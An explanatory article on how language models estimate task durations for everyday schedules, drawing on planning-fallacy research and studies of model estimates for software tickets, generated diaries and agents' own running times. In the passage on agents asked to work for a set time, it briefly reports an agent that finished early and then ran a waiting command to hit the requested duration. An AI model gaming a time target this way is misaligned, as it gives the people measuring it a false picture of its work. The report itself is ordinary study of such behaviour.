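# Why AI language models misjudge time and effort in everyday schedules and assume the plan will run smoothly

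## What a daily schedule has to get right

A large language model (here, a "model") is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to plan their days. A person types in what they have to do, and the chatbot returns a list of tasks with start times and durations. This schedule usually looks tidy, but the person may not be able to follow it. Psychologists have spent about half a century studying how people predict the time their own tasks will take. Research on models is much newer, and most of it concerns software work, travel plans or simulated tasks, so its results apply only partly to everyday schedules.

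Suppose someone has guests coming for lunch and asks a model to plan the morning. The timetable below is a made-up example of a model's reply.

| Start | Task | Planned length |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Tidy kitchen | 30 minutes |
| 9:30 | Groceries | 45 minutes |
| 10:15 | Clean bathroom | 30 minutes |
| 10:45 | Post a parcel | 15 minutes |
| 11:00 | Cook lunch | 60 minutes |
| 12:00 | Guests arrive | |

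This plan can go wrong in five ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A schedule may give a task the wrong amount of time. If it allows 45 minutes for a shopping trip and the shop is a 20-minute walk away, the walk there and back leaves only five minutes for shopping. The 45 minutes is a duration estimate, a length of time stated for a task before anyone does it.

Tasks may not fit together even if every duration is right. A schedule is feasible if it breaks no stated constraint, such as an opening hour, when every task takes exactly its planned time. If the person mentioned that the post office opens at eleven on Saturdays, scheduling the parcel for 10:45 makes the plan infeasible. The plan also sends the person out twice, with a bathroom task in between, which breaks no constraint but is a poor arrangement.

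A schedule also has to account for effort, meaning how physically and mentally demanding the tasks are for the person doing them, regardless of how long they take. Three hours of scrubbing, carrying and cooking without a break, followed by an afternoon of hosting, may be fine for one person and far too much for another with a bad back.

The plan also has no slack, which is unassigned time that can absorb a delay. The five tasks fill all three hours between nine and noon, so a ten-minute queue at the till pushes lunch back by ten minutes unless the person hurries or skips something. A plan like this depends on every task starting on time, taking its planned length and succeeding at the first attempt.

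The timetable also doesn't show what to do once the morning runs late. At 10:40, the person has only just unpacked the shopping and is 25 minutes behind. The parcel can probably wait until Monday, but the list doesn't show that it can be postponed and lunch can't. The person can ask for a new plan from scratch (replanning) or change only the parts that no longer work (repair).

Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. Doubling every duration would allow enough time for the queue, but someone following the schedule would still arrive at the post office when it is closed.

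### From a request to a timetable

A model writes its reply in small pieces of text, choosing each one based on the request and the text so far. Its training text contains many cleaning guides, recipes and sample routines, so "30 minutes" is a likely thing to write next to "tidy kitchen". The model then adds up these durations to get the start times. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and some can use a calendar or map to check an opening hour or a walking distance, but the model never tidies a kitchen or watches this particular person do it.

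The model usually has no information about the person's pace, the distance to the shop or how earlier Saturdays went. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which the company's model Claude estimated how long work tasks would take people, acknowledges that models similarly lack context about users' expertise, workflows and constraints. Anthropic expects memory features and links to other software to provide more of this context over time. That may happen later for housework than for office work, since hardly anyone records how long it takes to clean a bathroom.

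The meaning of "30 minutes" is also unclear. In *Time Predictions* (2018), a survey of research on how people judge durations, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe asking software developers to predict how long a programming task would take and then explain what they had meant by the number. Of the developers, 37% meant the time under ideal conditions, 27% meant the most likely time, 9% meant a cautious figure they were very unlikely to exceed, and 22% did not know. A model's "30 minutes" normally comes without a label too, even though a morning planned with five best-case estimates would go very differently from one planned with five cautious estimates.

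### Measuring the error

Suppose the person times the tasks that Saturday. The actual times below are again invented, and the rows are ordered from the shortest task to the longest.

| Task | Estimate (min) | Actual (min) | Estimate ÷ actual | Factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post a parcel | 15 | 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Tidy kitchen | 30 | 25 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Clean bathroom | 30 | 25 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
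| Groceries | 45 | 60 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Cook lunch | 60 | 90 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

If the ratio of estimated to actual time is above 1, the estimate was too long, and if it is below 1, the estimate was too short. Averaged over many tasks, the ratio measures bias. The average here (a geometric mean, explained below) is 1.02, so the estimates have almost no bias, but individual estimates can still be far off. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen strictly distinguish bias from accuracy because a set of predictions can have zero bias even when half are far too high and the other half far too low.

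The typical factor of error avoids this problem. Each task's factor is the larger of its estimated and actual times divided by the smaller, so an estimate of half the true time and an estimate of double the true time both count as a miss by a factor of 2. The typical factor is the geometric mean of these factors, found by multiplying all n of them together and taking the nth root. For two tasks missed by factors of 2 and 8, it is the square root of 16, or 4. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses this measure to test how well AI agents, which are models connected to tools to act over many steps, forecast their own running time. For the Saturday, the typical factor is 1.34.

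Rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks by length. It is 1 when the estimates and actual times give the same order, around 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The Saturday schedule scores 1, although all five of its durations are wrong. It would still score 1 if every task had taken three times as long.

The last measure is a slope. Plot the logarithm of each estimate against the logarithm of the actual time and fit a straight line:

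log(estimate) = α + β · log(actual)

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call β the compression exponent. At β = 1, a task that takes twice as long gets an estimate twice as long. The estimates may still all be too high by the same factor, which α measures. A β below 1 means compression, in which short tasks get too much time and long tasks too little. At β = 0.5, a task that takes four times as long gets an estimate only twice as long. In the Saturday schedule, β is about 0.6, because lunch took nine times as long as the parcel but was given only four times as much time.

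The morning's tasks actually take 210 minutes, so the guests wait half an hour for lunch. The estimates ranked the tasks perfectly and had almost no average bias, but the short tasks took 15 minutes less than estimated in total, while the long ones took 45 minutes more.

Research has also found that models can rank tasks by length well but estimate the lengths badly. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) examined how people in each occupation divide their working time, first by asking models how long each task takes. Combined with data on how often people do the tasks, the answers added up to more hours than survey data on the working week allow. The researchers then asked only which of two tasks takes longer, for every pair, and calculated the lengths with a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of constraints. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis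 for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for software work. A model's estimates correlated at 0.83 with staff members' own estimates on a logarithmic scale, but on average they agreed only to within a factor of two or three. The staff members' figures were also judgements rather than measured times. For a day at home, a good ranking is enough to identify which task needs the most time, but deciding when to start cooking requires a good estimate of how long it will take.

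A slope below 1 can be partly a statistical artefact. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen imagine several equally experienced workers doing the same task, with a sensible prediction of 100 hours for each. Luck makes some of them finish early and others take longer. If the cases are sorted by actual time, the "long" ones all look underestimated, although the task was the same for everyone. In a comparison of 13 studies, all seven that measured a task's size by its actual time or cost found larger tasks more underestimated, while those that used the predicted figure found little or no such effect. Experiments that fix the size in advance, for instance by the number of sheets of paper to count, still find compression, so the artefact doesn't fully explain it.

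Some compression of estimates toward the middle is also sensible. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the shop is two minutes away or twenty will be closest on average with a figure in between, but that figure will leave too little time for someone with a twenty-minute walk.

### The planning fallacy

People misjudge time too. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own schedules. They called this the planning fallacy and traced it to the kind of information people use, which can be singular information about the case at hand, such as the building, contractor, and site, or distributional information about how similar cases turned out.

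Kahneman and Tversky called predicting from the details of a plan the internal approach. It tends to produce underestimates, partly because people are bad at combining small risks intuitively. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no freak weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial. Adding a margin seldom helps enough, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. The external approach is to set aside the details and predict from how long such projects usually take. Roger Buehler, in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), uses the now common names for these approaches, the inside view and the outside view.

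Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) reported the classic measurements in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. They also asked for a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could" and another if everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Their best-case predictions averaged 27.4 days and their worst-case predictions 48.6, so even the worst-case average was shorter than the actual one. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction. The averages exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so they understate how long the whole group took.

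The students' predicted and actual times still correlated at 0.77, so those who expected to take longer generally did. As with the invented Saturday, the predictions were much more accurate about order than about length.

Buehler and colleagues found the same bias in smaller tasks. Students named a task outside their studies that they meant to finish within the week, such as cleaning the apartment or fixing a bicycle. They expected to finish in 5.0 days and reported taking 9.2. These tasks are closer to what someone might schedule for a Saturday at home, but both studies recorded the date of completion, not the hours of work. A student could finish cleaning four days late because they put off starting, even if they knew the cleaning itself would take two hours.

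The evidence that people underestimate hours of work is more mixed than the fame of the planning fallacy suggests. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency to underestimate across the studies they reviewed. Predictions for everyday tasks in the laboratory were about right on average, and people often allowed too much time for small tasks. Software projects of at least 100 hours did overrun, by a median of about 20%. They add what seems a fair caution, that laboratory tasks are short and rarely involve surprises, whereas tasks at home can run into problems such as screws that don't fit.

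In a further experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. On average, 71% of their remarks were about plans for the task and how it would go, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 7% were about past experience. In another experiment, students had a week or two to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those who only predicted a finishing time expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who first recalled earlier assignments still underestimated, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. The underestimate disappeared only in a group that also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went like the earlier ones, and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. However, their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for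 the students who only made a prediction.

We don't yet know whether models share the planning fallacy. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight older models, including GPT-4o, pairs of planning questions, with one neutral and one slanted version in each pair. The planning-fallacy score rose in all eight models when the question followed a message from a user showing some bias, and none of the other eight biases tested changed as consistently. But the score measures how far the slanted wording moves an answer. No task was carried out, so the study couldn't show whether one would run late. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did have real running times, and their agents mostly overestimated how long they needed. However, those agents were forecasting their own work, which is very different from a person's household tasks.

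There are reasons to expect either result. A model that writes out a morning step by step produces the sort of smooth scenario that people build when they take the inside view. But *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* attributes the human bias to the pleasure people take in expecting a task to be easy, and that pleasure has no obvious counterpart in a model. A model planning somebody else's day is also more like an onlooker, and onlookers in the 1994 experiments overestimated how long other people would take.

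The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even though they know similar ones took longer. A model with no record of earlier Saturdays may well schedule too little time for groceries, but lacking that information is a different fault from failing to use it. A fair test would give the model a log of those Saturdays and check whether its next estimate reflects them.

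## How accurately models estimate the length of people's tasks

Most of the evidence on how well models estimate the length of people's tasks comes from programming, because few households record how long their tasks take. Many software teams split their work into tickets, which are short written requests to fix a fault or add a feature, and log the hours each one takes.

### Software tickets with tracked times

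Anthropic wanted to use Claude's estimates to calculate how much time people save by working with AI, so it first checked them against 1,000 tickets from open-source projects. Each ticket included the developers' own estimate and the time they later recorded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, saw only the ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took.

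| Estimates from | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten other tickets with their true lengths | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude's estimates were nearly as good as a developer's for picking the longer of two jobs, but much less informative about how much longer it would take. The rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the estimates, support Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. The correlation of the logarithms, in the last column, also depends on the proportions between the estimates, and it shows a larger gap. Its square is the share of the variation in actual times, on a logarithmic scale, that the estimates account for, which is about 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude.

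The ten examples seem to have made little difference. With 1,000 tickets, each of these correlations has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, so both changes could be chance. But the examples may have brought all the estimates down to a more realistic level. The table wouldn't show this, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor leaves both correlations unchanged. Ten tickets from other people's projects are also weaker guidance than a log of one person's own work.

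Rewording the request changed the estimates only slightly. Anthropic tried several versions on 1,800 conversations each, with wording such as "employee with appropriate skills" or "skilled professional", and the estimates from different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. A chatbot that gives the same duration twice may still be wrong, since Claude's estimates correlated at only 0.46 with tracked times.

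Human estimates are often inaccurate too. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), a sceptical post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that for software tasks of a few hours, 33% of human estimates are accurate, 66% fall within a factor of two and 95% within a factor of four. The post's claim that a model is very unlikely to give a meaningful answer looks too pessimistic for software, because meaningless estimates wouldn't reach a rank correlation of 0.44 from a title and description alone.

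Anthropic also found that Claude compressed its estimates, giving short tickets too much time and long ones too little, more so than the developers did. Overall, its errors leaned towards overestimates. These findings are compatible if most tickets are short, and a model that overestimates the typical ticket can still plan too few hours for the whole list. In an invented example, eight tickets take 30 minutes each and two take eight hours each, and a model estimates one hour for every short ticket and four hours for every long one. Eight of the ten estimates are twice the true length, and the average ratio of estimate to actual time (the geometric mean) is about 1.5. Yet the tickets take 20 hours in total, while the estimates add up to only 16.

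Some of this compression follows from how little a ticket reveals. The slope β depends on the correlation of the logarithms, r, and on how widely the estimates and the actual times are spread:

β = r × (spread of log estimates ÷ spread of log actual times)

With a correlation of 0.46, the slope can't exceed 0.46 unless the estimates vary more than the actual times do. For the developers, the same limit is 0.67. Better information about a task would therefore allow a steeper slope, even with no other change to the model. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated better with tracked times than Sonnet 4's did, so newer models may do better still.

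### Estimates checked against other estimates

METR reports a much higher correlation, 0.83, but had no tracked times to compare with. In January 2026, seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same successful results without AI. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero minutes. To check GPT-5's figures, four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The staff had done all this work with AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken without AI.

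METR sets its 0.83 beside Anthropic's 0.67 for developers and 0.46 for Claude, but the comparison favours GPT-5. Matching a colleague's estimate is easier than matching the time a job actually took, because a person and a model can share the same misconception about how long it takes. GPT-5 also saw the finished code, whereas Claude had only a request for work that nobody had started, just as someone planning a Saturday has to estimate tasks before starting them.

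In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's time estimate was higher than the staff member's. METR thinks GPT-5's estimates were probably too high, partly because the model tended to count a session as successful when the user had quit, and because staff specialise and work faster than a generic experienced engineer. METR also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made their day's work, and every answer was lower than the speedup calculated from GPT-5's estimates.

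But the staff may also have guessed too low, so an estimate above theirs isn't necessarily above the true time. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, experts expected the tasks to take 8 to 16 hours, with an average of 12.5, but the actual times differed. The paper's possible explanations include that the experts assumed efficient work in a familiar routine and that extra requirements lengthened the job.

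### Asking for expert times in BRIDGE

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro how many minutes an expert would need for programming and security tasks. They gave the models far more guidance than most people include when they ask for a daily plan. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, the prompt included the issue's text and described the person doing the work as an experienced engineer who is moderately familiar with the code, writes proper tests and has no AI help. The model had to return a single number and break it down into investigation, implementation and testing.

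The prompt also supplied calibration anchors, which are reference durations for typical kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Reference time |
|---|---|
| Typos, one-line changes, obvious faults | 5–15 minutes |
| Some investigation, changes to one to three files | 15–60 minutes |
| Several components, significant testing | 1–4 hours |
| Architectural changes, extensive debugging | More than 4 hours |

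Annotators had already sorted the 500 issues into four categories by expected human time, with boundaries at 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. The anchors in the prompt use the same boundaries, so the models in effect had the scale of the answer. Both models' estimates were still compressed and barely differed between the longer categories. The prompt also included an instruction to "err slightly toward higher estimates when uncertain", on the grounds that engineers typically underestimate, so it is unclear whether the models would lean high or low on these issues without it.

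The security tasks came from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition puzzles with recorded human times from under five minutes to more than 24 hours. The prompt again had anchors, this time from five minutes to over ten hours. It had no instruction to err high, but it included a warning that people often lose time to dead ends in such puzzles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked the puzzles roughly in the right order by length but consistently overestimated how long they took.

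Part of that error probably arises because the estimates were compared with first-solve times, meaning how long the fastest competitors took, while the prompt asked about an experienced person working alone. Even a perfect answer to the prompt would usually be longer than the first-solve time. The same mismatch could arise at home if someone compared a model's estimate for an average cook with their own best time.

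Liu and colleagues had a different method of their own, and it did better without using the task descriptions at all. It assumes that tasks which take people longer also defeat more models. The chance that a given model solves a given task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to records of which models had solved which tasks. For the METR tasks that already had human times, the logarithm of the time rose roughly in a straight line with b, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. They could then convert the difficulty of a new task into minutes. On Cybench, 92.3% of the resulting times fell between half and double the first-solve time, although the test left out puzzles that no model had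 solved.

The method can't be used for housework because there are no records of dozens of models succeeding or failing at cleaning a bathroom. It also inherits any bias in METR's human times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it timed usually had the same instructions as the agents and knew less about the task than a professional would in their own job, so their times are probably longer than an expert's. A house-sitter cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen would be slower than the owner for the same reason, so "cook lunch" has no single correct length unless the request makes clear who is cooking and where.

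### Comparing invented days with real ones

No published study appears to compare models' estimates with measured times for chores, cooking, errands or study at home. Anthropic's collection of conversations includes food preparation, which Claude estimated at about half an hour per task, but those tasks involved work like planning or pricing a menu, and nobody timed them. In the closest available research, models generate whole days of activities for imaginary people, and researchers compare these with surveys of how real people spent their days.

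Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, used data on 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey, which covers one day per respondent. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, each person's gender, age, race, education and income. Each model then divided the 1,440 minutes of a typical day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and "other". By elimination, "other" must cover most housework, shopping, childcare and travel. Survey respondents spent an average of 349 minutes on it, nearly six hours. The models gave it much less, often close to nothing, and their answers clustered around a few round numbers of hours.

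This is the best available hint that models allow too little time for household work, but the study's design may exaggerate the problem. The prompt told each model to maximise overall happiness, which could lead it to leave out cleaning. It also asked for a typical day, which suggests a working day, whereas at least a quarter of the respondents did no paid work on the day they recorded. That difference would also explain some of the missing variety. And because the models divided the day into categories without listing tasks, the low figures could mean that they left chores out rather than underestimated how long chores take.

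Qi and colleagues also found that models often produced similar, template-like days for different groups of people. For instance, respondents living with a spouse spent relatively more time in the "other" category, and several models hardly reflected this. However, the prompt printed in the paper doesn't include marital status, so the result is little evidence of how a model would adjust for someone who mentioned a partner or children.

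Travel surveys give a closer view of individual activities. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models*, Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 write weekday travel diaries for 2,143 imaginary residents of Connecticut. Each diary lists when trips start and end, so the gap between two trips shows how long the person stayed somewhere. The researchers sorted these stays into six bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and compared the share in each band with a survey of real residents. They also scored the diaries on the number of trips, their purposes and the means of transport.

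Llama 3's diaries were more realistic overall than those from conventional statistical models, with an average score of 0.692 against 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 did particularly well on trip purposes, but the statistical models did better on the length of stays and the number of trips. The statistical models had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same survey used for the test, while Llama 3 had no exposure to it. Seven runs of the whole procedure produced almost identical patterns of stay lengths, so averaging several runs would not have removed the error.

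In the paper's three sample diaries, all nine car trips last between 45 and 55 minutes, although the distances range from 3.1 to 12.1 miles. One 4.8-mile errand takes 45 minutes. In the survey, after the researchers removed extreme values, the average trip covered 5.1 miles in about 16 minutes, so a person following the diary's timetable would reach the shop about half an hour early. Three diaries chosen as illustrations can't represent all 2,143, but they do show extreme compression of travel times.

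*Human Mobility Modeling with Household Coordination Activities under Limited Information* (2024) reports a better match. The durations of activities in its model-generated days closely followed the distributions in two reference datasets, one national and one from Southern California, and GPT-4o mini came closest. The system retrieved relevant information for the model, which someone typing a list of errands into a chatbot may not do. The models also struggled to produce realistic days with more than eight activities, and a busy Saturday can easily include that many.

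Even a close match of this kind doesn't show that individual estimates are right. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) reviews the field and lists how each study judged its results. For generated diaries, the usual test is whether the overall distributions resemble real ones. A model could swap the true times of two tasks, allowing an hour for posting a parcel and ten minutes for the weekly shop, and the schedule would be useless even though its distribution of times matched the real one exactly.

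Generated days can also contain more obvious errors. One phone-use log in *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage* (2025) had over 42 hours of use in a single day.

### Do models underestimate?

Models do not consistently underestimate how long tasks take. Claude tended to overestimate the time needed for software tickets, as did GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for security puzzles. Models did underestimate long software tasks, judging by the times Anthropic tracked. Whether they underestimate household tasks is untested. The low figures for "other" activities suggest that they do, but the sample car trips suggest overestimation.

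Garikaparthi (2026) found in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that models overestimated their own running time by a factor of four to seven, but this isn't evidence of how accurately they estimate the length of people's tasks.

Models' tendency to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones may explain why so many people believe they usually underestimate. Someone who finishes a short task early moves on and probably never thinks about the estimate, but a long task that overruns makes everything after it late. A person could receive eight estimates that were too long and two that were too short, and remember only the two that made them late.

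An invented example shows how much depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model's estimates follow this rule, with all times in minutes:

estimate = √(40 × actual time)

The slope β is 0.5, and the estimate for a 40-minute task is exactly right. The estimate is 20 minutes for a 10-minute task and 80 minutes for a 160-minute task.

| Tasks in the day | Actual total (min) | Planned total (min) | Outcome |
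|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve of 10 minutes | 120 | 240 | Done two hours early |
| One of 160 minutes | 160 | 80 | 80 minutes late |
| Four of 10 minutes, one of 160 minutes | 200 | 160 | 40 minutes late |

A day of small errands therefore looks fuller than it is, and the person may put off things they had time for. A day built around one big job, such as clearing out a garage, looks shorter than it is and runs well over. On the mixed day, the order of the tasks also matters. If the person does the short tasks first and starts each one as soon as the last is finished, they begin the long task 40 minutes ahead of schedule and finish it 40 minutes behind. If they do the long task first, they start the first errand 80 minutes late and make up only ten minutes with each errand. Both orders end at the same time, but the person is much more likely to miss a shop's closing time with the second.

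The way a person writes the list would also matter. Under the same rule, a model would estimate 80 minutes for "clean the flat" as one 160-minute task, but a total of 320 minutes for the same cleaning split into sixteen 10-minute tasks. A model that sees the whole list might notice the discrepancy, and nobody seems to have tested this with chores. Still, it's a reason to be wary of comparing a model's estimates for a vague plan and a detailed one.

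Real household estimates may be less compressed than this. A slope of 0.5 is close to what Anthropic's correlation would allow for software tickets, which often concern code the model has never seen, whereas most kitchens are fairly alike. Household tasks also tend to vary less in length, which limits the error, because with this slope a task has to be four times longer than the break-even length before its estimate is wrong by a factor of two.

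If household estimates do show compression, though, adding the same percentage to every estimate won't correct it. Doubling the estimates in the example would give the 160-minute job the right amount of time, but would allow eight hours for two hours of errands.

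## Where a model's time estimates come from

Several things could lead a model to allow 45 minutes for a grocery trip that takes an hour. The figure may be a standard one from its training text, or the user may not have mentioned how far away the shop is. The schedule looks the same either way, but giving the model the distance would help only in the second case.

| Possible cause | What it would mean for the groceries | Evidence so far |
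|---|---|---|
| Durations learned from text | 45 minutes is what planning guides usually print | Mostly conjecture |
| No feedback | The model never finds out that the trip took an hour | Measured for models' own work, conjecture for household tasks |
| Missing facts about the person | The request doesn't mention the 20-minute walk | Measured in one home, with a small effect |
| How difficult the task sounds | Shopping sounds easy, so it gets little time | One small experiment, where one model of four showed it |
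| Pull toward typical values | Most errands get about 45 minutes, whatever they involve | Strong in two agents, weak in three later ones |

The clearest test is to ask a model how long it will take to do a task itself, because an experimenter can time the model's work to the second. That is much harder to arrange for a person cleaning a bathroom.

### Models' estimates of their own running time

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, from writing a one-line program to drafting essays and solving logic puzzles. Each model first estimated how many seconds it would need. The tasks then took between 1 and 90 seconds, measured from the request to the end of the reply.

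| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | Not significant |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | Not significant |

The headline finding that models overestimate their own time by a factor of four to seven applies only to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The two small open models usually underestimated their time. The difference may be partly because the small models ran on separate hardware, where the same task could take much longer.

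In an experiment with GPT-5 alone, Garikaparthi raised the amount of reasoning the model did before answering from the lowest setting to the highest, and its median overestimate fell from a factor of 7.8 to 3.8. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to the extra reasoning slowing the work, which brought the running time closer to the estimates, and not to any improvement in GPT-5's ability to predict its speed.

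GPT-5 finished each of six longer jobs, such as building a web page or repairing a program, in 41 to 75 seconds, and its estimates were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o's two shortest runs on the same jobs ended within 12 seconds, and its estimates for them were 11 and 15 times too long. Its other four runs lasted about ten minutes each, and it underestimated three of them. GPT-4o erred in both directions, though six jobs are too few to establish a pattern.

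In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published a much larger test of newer agents. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing test collections, covering exam questions, programming, office software, web research and automated research. Each agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, it did the task with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast (min) | Median actual time (min) | Average forecast ÷ actual | Typical factor of error | Slope β |
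|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 | 13 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |

All three slopes are close to 1, so these forecasts show little of the compression found in models' estimates of people's software tasks. Sol's main error was a consistent overestimate, and dividing all its forecasts by three would remove most of it. Rescaling wouldn't help Fable or Astra much. Their forecasts were only 30% to 40% too high on average but were still typically off by a factor of almost three, so most of their error was scatter in both directions.

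Each agent did each task only once, so some of the scatter may come from variation between runs. The running time also depends on how busy and how fast the company's servers are, which an agent can't know in advance.

Working for a set time is a different skill from forecasting how long a task will take. Someone can clean for exactly 30 minutes without knowing how long the whole flat would take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work, Astra missed the requested time by a typical factor of only 1.18. It could check a clock while working, and in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they reviewed, it appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait.

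### Why agents overestimate when people underestimate

Most of these agents' forecasts were too long, whereas people in planning-fallacy studies tend to finish later than they predicted. The agents probably overestimate because their training text mostly describes people at work. A person may need an afternoon to write a program that a model writes in a minute, so an agent that starts from the human figure has to shorten it a lot. Garikaparthi similarly describes the estimates of GPT-5 and GPT-4o as human-scale durations for work that takes seconds.

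Agents do adjust somewhat for their own speed. In an earlier experiment with 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whose time the models had to estimate. Claude Fable 5's estimates for "a skilled human professional" were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%, so the difference isn't just sensitivity to wording. The gap grew with task length, from none for short tasks to roughly tenfold for long ones. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a large piece of programming software, Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, or about two years of full-time work.

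The adjustment may simply be too small, but the experiment can't confirm this because nobody timed people on the same tasks. Suppose an agent reaches its own forecast by taking a human duration and dividing it by how much faster it assumes it is. Then:

(forecast for itself ÷ its actual time) = (estimate for a person ÷ the person's actual time) × (true speed advantage ÷ assumed speed advantage)

An agent might forecast that its own tasks will take three times as long as they do, and also assume that it works three times as fast as a person.

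| How much faster the agent really is | Its estimates for people are |
|---|---|
| 3 times | three times too long |
| 9 times | right on average |
| 18 times | half the true time |

A model could therefore make the same error about its own work whether it overestimates, underestimates or correctly estimates how long people take. Garikaparthi writes that models can reasonably estimate how long tasks take people, but the experiments don't test this.

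### Durations learned from text

Models learn from far more written statements about time than any person could read, but people write about some durations more often than others. *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that people rarely state the obvious, so ordinary durations are often missing from text. *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (Zhou, Ning and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that hardly anyone writes that opening a door took three seconds, but someone may well write that it took an hour.

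Zhou and colleagues' 2020 study also tried to correct for this by training a model on 25 million statements about time from a large news archive. Some stated a duration outright, such as resting for two hours, and others only limited it. If someone opened a door during a fire alarm, for instance, opening the door took no longer than the alarm. The model predicted durations about 40% better than BERT, an early language model that gave no meaningful pattern of durations for events that last days. So text does contain usable information about ordinary durations, some of it indirect. Current models learn from much more text and may pick up such clues without special training.

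Recipes, how-to guides and travel itineraries probably have a different bias. They often give a nominal time, which is how long a task takes under standard conditions and leaves out finding a clean pan or waiting for a bus. A model that repeats nominal times would make a day's schedule too short. But this is conjecture, and stories about unusually slow events would push estimates the other way. Knowing that a model learned from text is not enough to predict whether its estimates will be too long or too short, because that depends on which kind of text influences the answer more.

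Agents may sometimes draw on particular texts, though the evidence is slight. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a person would need to write a well-known program, the agents occasionally named its original author.

Researchers could use recipes to test directly whether a model's time estimates come from text. They could time home cooks making dishes whose printed times are wrong, and ask models how long each dish takes. If the estimates follow the printed times more closely than the measured ones, text is the likely source. The test would need both recipes that overstate the time and recipes that understate it. If they all understated it, a model that gives short estimates for everything would look as if it were copying the recipes.

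### No feedback about how long things took

A model can write thousands of lunch schedules without learning how any of them turned out, whereas someone who has cooked the same lunch twenty times has had many chances to notice that it takes 90 minutes. The model usually lacks the relevant measurement even for its own work. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code (tokens are the small pieces of text a model writes) might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and nothing in the request shows which machine is in use.

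Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how much agents depend on outside evidence of time. They took 23 tasks that each agent had finished and asked it how long the work had taken. With the session's record available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, this rose to 5.4. Astra's typical error factor grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6.

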